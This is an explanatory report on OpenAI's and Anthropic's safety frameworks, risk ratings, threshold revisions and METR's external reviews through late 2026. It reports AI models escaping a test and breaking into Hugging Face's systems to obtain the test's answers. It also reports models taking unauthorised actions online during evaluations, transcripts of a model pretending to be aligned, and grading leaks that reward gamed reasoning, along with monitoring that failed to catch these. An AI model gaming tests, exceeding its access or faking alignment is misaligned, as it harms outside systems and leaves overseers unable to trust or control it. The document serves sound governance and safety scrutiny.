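Uncertain ratings can also move up, as Astra's did. Before OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, experts had the model attack a well-defended web browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. No comparable follow-up is known for GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating. OpenAI kept strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release, and by August it was describing its earlier models as "assessed at the High" threshold, without the reservation it had attached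 to the first of them.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it provisionally applied the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4. This tier of its safety framework requires stricter protections against theft of the model and its use in making weapons. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under its ordinary tier.

Anthropic had left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and no later determination is known as of early December 2026. Anthropic soon had stronger models to assess, and it replaced the framework in February 2026, so it had little reason to reassess Opus 4 under the old rule. Its statement about Mythos 5 a year later was still hedged, even though that model was much more capable. A provisional finding can therefore lapse without being resolved. This mattered little to the public while Anthropic kept similar protections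 in place, but nobody can say whether the original precaution was necessary. A record of which precautions proved necessary would help a regulator judge how cautious a developer is.

### The July 2026 intrusion and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's answers. OpenAI was treating Sol as High, but several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). Under the framework, a Critical rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

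A model meets the Critical definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. One intrusion can hardly prove the first criterion, which requires success against many systems. It could satisfy the second, depending on how new the strategy was and how well defended the target was. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the line on a plain reading, since they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

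OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report. It answered indirectly in its 7 August announcement about Astra, where it wrote that it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High and not Critical, and that Astra had played no part in the intrusion. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the "first model we are designating at this level", which implies that it had not given either of the July models that rating.

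This answer is plausible for Sol. Astra did far better than Sol on OpenAI's new test of recently disclosed flaws, as one would expect if the two were on different sides of a threshold. OpenAI has been much less clear about the unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that this model had a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it without naming it. There is no known published rating for the model, nor any known test results that would let outsiders work one out. "Not designated" could mean that OpenAI assessed the model and found it below Critical, or that it never made a formal determination.

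The technical report appeared on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI published these embarrassing admissions itself, which makes it harder to argue that the company hides all bad news. However, the admissions concern OpenAI's supervision of the models more than the models' rating.

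The intrusion also reopened the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that the model behind it "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. His argument threatens OpenAI's position even if, as OpenAI holds, High capability triggers the safeguards only in combination with long-range autonomy. A High model that had operated alone for days had probably met both conditions by July. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because different models carried it out.

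On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its monitoring at that point had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI could say that the framework did not require the safeguards there because a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". That may be correct under the framework's wording, but it shows how narrow the rule was, since OpenAI later concluded that the protections it applied to customers' use at the time would have prevented the intrusion.

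### What became of the disputed rule

After July, OpenAI adopted requirements closer to the Midas Project's reading than to its own. It now monitors every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. This requirement depends on the model's capability and has no condition about long-range autonomy. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for its successes.

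OpenAI has changed its written rule less than its practice. In February it promised to make the rule's meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI has named as its framework under California law, has no equivalent of the disputed clause. It says only in general terms that OpenAI will fit its safeguards to a model's capabilities and use. Whichever reading of the clause was right, violating it would therefore no longer breach the document that California law obliges OpenAI to follow.

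Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before it had done so. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and no amended version of the disputed clause is known as of early December 2026.

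## Anthropic's revised risk ratings of August 2026

Anthropic's revisions of August 2026 mostly ran against its own interest, whereas OpenAI had read its disputed rule in the way that relieved it of an obligation. In its second risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated three of four catastrophic risks higher than it had in February and admitted that one of the February ratings had been too low from the start.

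A risk report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk across all its models, including those that only its staff use. Unlike a system card, it also assesses whether the company's filters, monitoring and security would prevent harm, so a rating can be wrong even if every test of the model was right.

### Four ratings in February and August

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February and focused on Claude Opus 4.6. The second, the August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's models up to 15 July. Both rate the same four dangers, although Anthropic renamed the first from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

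| Danger | February rating | August rating | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model works against the people relying on it | Very low but not negligible | Low | Models had broken into real systems during tests |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | Low | Models improved and the best tests stopped registering it |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, with February's rating also restated as low | Filters had not been running for some users |
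| Better-resourced groups make new kinds of these weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low | No change |

The rating for automated research rose from "very low" to "low" because circumstances changed. By the summer, Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and the company thought its own research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. This does not mean "very low" was wrong for the weaker models of February. METR (2026) agreed with the February conclusion in May, even though it found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The February report gives the rating as "very low", although a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists it as unchanged at "low".

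The rating for known weapons, by contrast, rose because Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about its safeguards when it issued the February report.

### Eleven months without filters

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its stronger models with blocking classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses for human feedback, where contractors talk to its models and judge the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the August report as saying that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

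Outside vendors vetted these contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the danger in the third row of the table, so the vendors might have let in the people the classifiers were meant to stop. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

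The cause was a software flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. A company would normally rely on logs to catch in later review what a filter misses, but the contractors' traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The review system would therefore have shown no alerts from these platforms whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous, and one could tell only from the raw transcripts.

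The gap closed in April 2026, the same month an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software direct access to the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was available this way for about two weeks without its biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had taken the model's weights or reached customer data. The tip may have led staff to examine the platforms and find the larger gap, but The Next Web does not connect the two events.

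### How much the transcript review can show

To check whether anyone had exploited the missing filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the developer can fix weaknesses. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

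This is fairly good evidence against open misuse. Anthropic screened every message instead of a sample, so it would probably have flagged a contractor who bluntly asked for help with a weapon.

The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. They contain dangerous requests by design, so a malicious contractor would be hardest to spot there, and Anthropic's footnote singled out a red-teaming job as a way to gain access. The staff read only 30 of these transcripts. If those 30 came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and exactly one of the 378 was real misuse, the staff had about an 8% chance of reading it. Reading all 378 would have been a modest task for a company of Anthropic's size. Even then, the staff might not have been able to identify misuse, since an honest and a dishonest red-teamer can type the same words. Background checks on the people who wrote the most worrying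 requests could reveal more than the transcripts.

The review also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, particularly from people who disguised their purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another automated search that summer, which scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a fourth because it overlooked a separate set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The contractor review should be less prone to gaps in coverage because it included every message sent.

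Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects to this kind of reasoning because someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck at only one point, and a single exchange could then help a great deal. If he is right, the shortness of the conversations is weak evidence that the risk was low, and Anthropic's conclusion rests mainly on the screening.

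### Restating the February verdict

In February, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. About 50,000 contractors had such an exemption, but Anthropic had not vetted them. It now acknowledges that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where harm could arise. This was a genuine error, since the description of the safeguards would have been false even if the report had rated the risk as high. Anthropic therefore revised the February rating for known weapons from very low to low.

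That is consistent with its conclusion that the gap probably did no harm, because a risk rating should also reflect how much a company may not know. Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If one safeguard can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, there is less reason to trust the rest. This also explains why the August rating is no better than the restated one, although the gap had closed by then. Mowshowitz, who disputes much of the report, thought Anthropic was right to make undiscovered issues its main worry.

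The August report describes other safeguards that failed unnoticed. Some transcripts showed a model pretending to be aligned, and the filters meant to keep them out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models. Anthropic had also believed more than once that it had stopped nearly all leaks of its models' written reasoning into the grading of their answers, but then found more. Such leaks can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a better grade, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad behaviour. The leaks affected an estimated 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview.

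Anthropic gave the restatement little prominence. According to Mowshowitz, it is in subsection 4.6.1, and the description of the gap is in 4.5.8.2.2. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. The security blog called the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade", meaning a downgrade of Anthropic's safety verdict, because the stated risk went up. Mowshowitz's commentary covers the report almost section by section but gives the restatement one sentence. People still relying on the February report most need a correction like this, and a dated notice at the front of that report would serve them better than a subsection of the later one.

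The revision was also slow. If Anthropic discovered the gap when it closed it in April, the company kept the "very low" rating for about four months after it had reason to doubt that rating. Reviewing 133 million exchanges takes time, and Anthropic publishes risk reports only every three to six months. But METR wrote in May that it expected the company to update the public version of the February report in response to criticism of another section, and Anthropic could have added a note on the filters then.

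The restatement caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but it did not change any conclusion about what the company should do. In February, Anthropic had written that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", and that its work therefore passed a cost-benefit test. It reached the same conclusion in August. Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium". The case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will publish an unflattering correction, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a correction required it to withdraw a model.

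### The contested misalignment rating

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the dates of these disclosures. On 30 July, the company disclosed the first three break-ins, in which a misconfigured test had connected Claude models to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. In all of these cases, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal for such tests.

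Anthropic wrote that it had chosen "low" to reflect greater uncertainty, but that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It did not say that the February rating had been wrong. Its argument for "very low" divides misalignment into types and considers how likely each is to occur, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Choosing "low" was a reasonable response to a surprise that the argument did not directly address, though the rating now differs from the one the argument likely supports.

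The February rating may still deserve a second look. The fourth break-in, which Anthropic found in August, happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic's records already contained evidence of the break-in when the company wrote that report, but nobody had found it. Anthropic could reply that the February rating covered the danger of a model tampering with the organisation that uses it, and that breaking into an outside system during a faulty test is a different kind of failure. Anthropic is not known to have restated the rating.

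The public knows that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the August rating from a review by Mythos 5, which Anthropic published. The company gave an instance of the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the misalignment section misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to it, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The Next Web does not identify them or describe their arguments, so outsiders cannot judge whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how the change would look.

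The review called the section candid and largely faithful to the internal record but made three criticisms. First, one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, the section relied on a mechanism for keeping data out of training that had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. The review argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

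The review cannot substitute for an outside one, although a developer that wanted only reassurance would hardly have published it. The review opened with a disclosure of the conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic’s assessment of Claude models". Mythos 5 was also one of the two models on which the misalignment section concentrated. If it had been misaligned in a way that Anthropic's tests missed, which is the possibility the section was supposed to assess, its opinion of the section would have been worthless. Its criticisms are more informative than its praise, because Anthropic had the records to contest them and did not.

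### METR's October review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one when the August report came out, but METR reviewed the misalignment section under an agreement with Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had recently announced that it would give independent evaluators wider access, but METR had begun this review under the older terms.

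Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They did make minor changes after its comments, mostly to wording, and improved part of their method.

The limited access is a more serious weakness than the veto. A reviewer who has only a developer's report can find gaps in the argument and unsupported claims, but is unlikely to find a problem the developer does not know about. No reader of the February report could have discovered that the filters were off on the contractor platforms, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms. A reviewer needs to see how the systems are configured, or interview the people who run them, to find that kind of error.

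The veto did not alter this review, but it makes a series of reviews harder to interpret. If a developer can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, even if each is honest. METR's statement about redactions helps readers interpret the published reviews, but they also need to know whether any went unpublished. METR obtained better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw extensive internal data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

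### Praise for the disclosure and criticism of the reasoning

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports and wrote that this one changed his mind. Anthropic had voluntarily revealed a series of embarrassing failures, and he found them no worse than he would have expected of a company in its position. This left him somewhat more positive about Anthropic, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The fully redacted incident makes that condition hard to check.

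He was much less impressed by the case for low risk and had expected better arguments. Since these were presumably the best Anthropic could find, reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He would have been inclined to rate the misalignment risk as medium, and thought "very low" would have been misleading at best. He objected, among other things, that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total could not be very low. Anthropic had assessed that risk separately from its main calculation, which covers only accidental misalignment, but the total risk includes both.

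His most damaging objection is to Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models began to behave dangerously inside the company, a claim its argument relies on heavily. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and broke into real systems in some of them. The company found out only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The contractor gap supports the same objection, although it involved human users. In both cases, Anthropic believed a barrier was in place, and its routine checks did not reveal that it was missing.

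Some reactions combined praise and criticism. Commenting on the failed training-data filters, Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, wrote that this was "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence", but that it was good of Anthropic to release the information. The Next Web considered the contractor gap the report's most serious issue, and noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic said it had disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. Until those developers report what they find, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's safeguards fail more often than theirs or Anthropic is more willing to disclose failures.

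## Anthropic's AI research threshold and METR's reviews

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It had changed its definition of the dangerous capability three times between February and July. Changing a capability threshold can reverse a finding of danger as completely as correcting a score can, and it can also prevent the finding from being made.

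### Four definitions in fifteen months

AI that does AI research is a concern because it could improve its successors faster than people can test them, which would bring other dangers sooner. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The table shows each later wording of the threshold alongside what the company was deciding at the time.

| Policy version | Threshold for automated AI research | What Anthropic was deciding |
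|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | On 10 February 2026, that Opus 4.6 was below the lower level |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Lower level gone. AI must "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | In the February risk report, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low |
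| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Five days later, to offer Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The overall pace of progress must actually double, plausibly in large part because of AI | In the August risk report, that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" |

When Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below the lower level, it admitted that ruling that level out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and dropped that level. Anthropic had nothing to retract, since it had found Opus 4.6 to be below the level. But if Mythos Preview could do an entry-level researcher's job in April, that ability alone would no longer have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy.

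A model that crosses the remaining threshold still counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company must submit any heavily redacted risk report on such a model to a full outside review. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its competitors, it must delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

### Doubling productivity and doubling progress

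Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. Readers had told it that the February wording could require AI to double the pace at which overall capabilities improve, or only to double how much each researcher gets done. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace of improvement.

In the July version of the policy, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

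If a model doubled every researcher's output, and algorithms therefore improved at twice their usual pace, which is a generous assumption, they would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. Computing power would still only triple, because faster researchers do not make chips arrive sooner. The total gain would be 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress and well short of two. Two years of progress would be an 81-fold gain, and reaching it in one year would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times their usual pace. Even the 27-fold estimate is probably too high, because researchers with more ideas still have to wait for computers to test them.

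This model would cross the threshold on the productivity reading but not on the other. Anthropic's best internal model may be in that position. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which saw the polls while studying the company, treated them as very loose evidence and estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. If the staff were even roughly right, Anthropic had passed the productivity mark by a wide margin.

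The February wording favours Anthropic's reading, since a model that compresses two years of progress into one has doubled progress, whatever its effect on individual researchers. That puts Anthropic in a better position than OpenAI was in when it reinterpreted its rule on misalignment safeguards. But Anthropic described the extent of its changes differently in two places. On its policy page, it called the edits minor and said that neither significantly changed the substance. In the changelog inside the policy, it made a similar general statement but added that the threshold edit "involves some substantive changes", which the web page did not mention.

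The July change settled a case the earlier wordings had left open. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it, restoring the old pace. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. That is a sensible thing to watch for, but under this rule a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing the threshold, and progress could jump if computing power became plentiful again.

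The July wording is more precise than earlier versions in some ways. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. The new wording drops the fixed comparison with 2018 to 2024. Outsiders could estimate progress in those years from public records, but only Anthropic knows what rate it would have expected.

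The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the 15 July cutoff for models covered in the August risk report. Anthropic judged those models by the new definition and disclosed the changed thresholds in their own section near the front of the report.

### The May change for novel weapons

On 26 May Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". Its first such threshold, added in March 2025, covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The revised one covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred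 leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

The test is now easier to apply, because an assessor can ask whether the team would still need the specialist. It also covers well-funded groups that are not states. But a model that halved the time such a team needed, without replacing the specialist, would arguably provide substantial uplift and still fall below the new threshold. Mowshowitz thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would consider only that one. Anthropic rated the risk from these weapons as low both before and after the change, so no known determination depended on the change.

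### A survey of sixteen employees

The February risk report was the first to apply the rewritten policy, but it used evidence gathered under the old one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher and so could not automate research as a whole. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk.

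METR's most basic objection was to the survey's answer options. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and the most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero, so sixteen such answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

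The survey's wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because its own trials had shown that software developers are poor at estimating AI's effect on their work.

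Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR pointed out that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if every conversation was fair, this checking was selective, because some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question. METR had no reason to think the five came under strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It classed the problem as minor.

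One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic wrongly counted the missing answer as a judgment that the model was below the threshold. The correct result was that, after the follow-ups, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR called the error a significant issue in its original review because the survey was Anthropic's main evidence.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which tried to rule out full automation even though AI could speed up progress enormously without it. Models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. METR recommended tracking measures that would detect such a speed-up earlier, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research.

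Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. This distinction matters when assessing a developer's honesty, because a company can reach a correct conclusion by a method that would have produced the same conclusion even if that conclusion were false.

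METR began the review on 6 March, saw some non-public evidence, and sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March. By late April it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it wrote a second version of the review that left out its objection to that account and one minor objection. METR published both versions and recommended the original, which keeps the error on record because it assessed the report as Anthropic first issued it. The log on Anthropic's policy page has no entry about the correction up to 26 May.

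### METR's November finding

By the summer, outside tests could no longer settle the question. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the published summary.

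METR then obtained much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

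On 5 November METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. Bot Mutiny summarises METR as finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

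Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. It wrote in the public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

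The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it left out the most important doubt, which was that the company might already have crossed its threshold. The private report included that possibility, but readers of the public one would have concluded that the company had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also handled uncertainty differently with Opus 4, which it put under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. For automated research, it considered a crossing plausible but did not declare one.

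METR's companion study covers October, when Anthropic had stronger models, and estimates how fast the company was improving them. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

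Most of the team concluded from this and other evidence that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes hard to dispute only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders therefore could not tell from Anthropic's products whether the company had crossed its threshold.

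Outsiders cannot fully check METR's answer either. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason when the danger in question is faster AI development, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and the public cannot tell how much each consideration counted. METR was able to say where redactions affected its conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had seen. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

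### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's study and the July wording that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the study and was giving a personal opinion.

That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain, even if METR's central estimates are right. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old rate. Anthropic's current pace would then be twice the old rate but only about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. The policy requires a doubling relative to both the fastest earlier rate and "the rate we'd expect", which, even after three revisions of the threshold, could mean either the old trend or the pace without AI. Anthropic will decide which meaning applies.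 Its progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which makes the later increase look larger.

### Do thresholds bend when a model reaches them?

In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would prefer developers to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count, because a commitment made in advance is supposed to bind a company that is rushing towards a release.

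Anthropic's history gives him some support. When it replaced its first policy in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, as one reading of the rules required. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
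- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic began tracking these gaps.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up of the model. The new policy asked for informal estimates instead.

Anthropic disclosed these shortfalls voluntarily and judged that none had posed more than minimal risk. But it dealt with the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rule it had broken. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better. In the same rewrite, it turned a threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves without human help into a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it now believed that such abilities did not require stricter safeguards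 at the level it had first set.

The 2024 rewrite also replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model is safely below each threshold. In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter feared that employees would now design tests "on the fly" and leave the decision to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model. Another replied that the old policy had never fully specified any test.

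Anthropic similarly narrowed a safeguard in May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4 under its stricter security standard. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

Anthropic defends itself by saying that its early definitions were poor. It calls the threshold for automated research "difficult to operationalize", and *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company admitted capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Anthropic publishes every version of the policy and logs the changes, which its board must approve. It has also added thresholds, including both discussed here. Mowshowitz himself accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because a company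 that can never relax a rule will avoid making strict ones.

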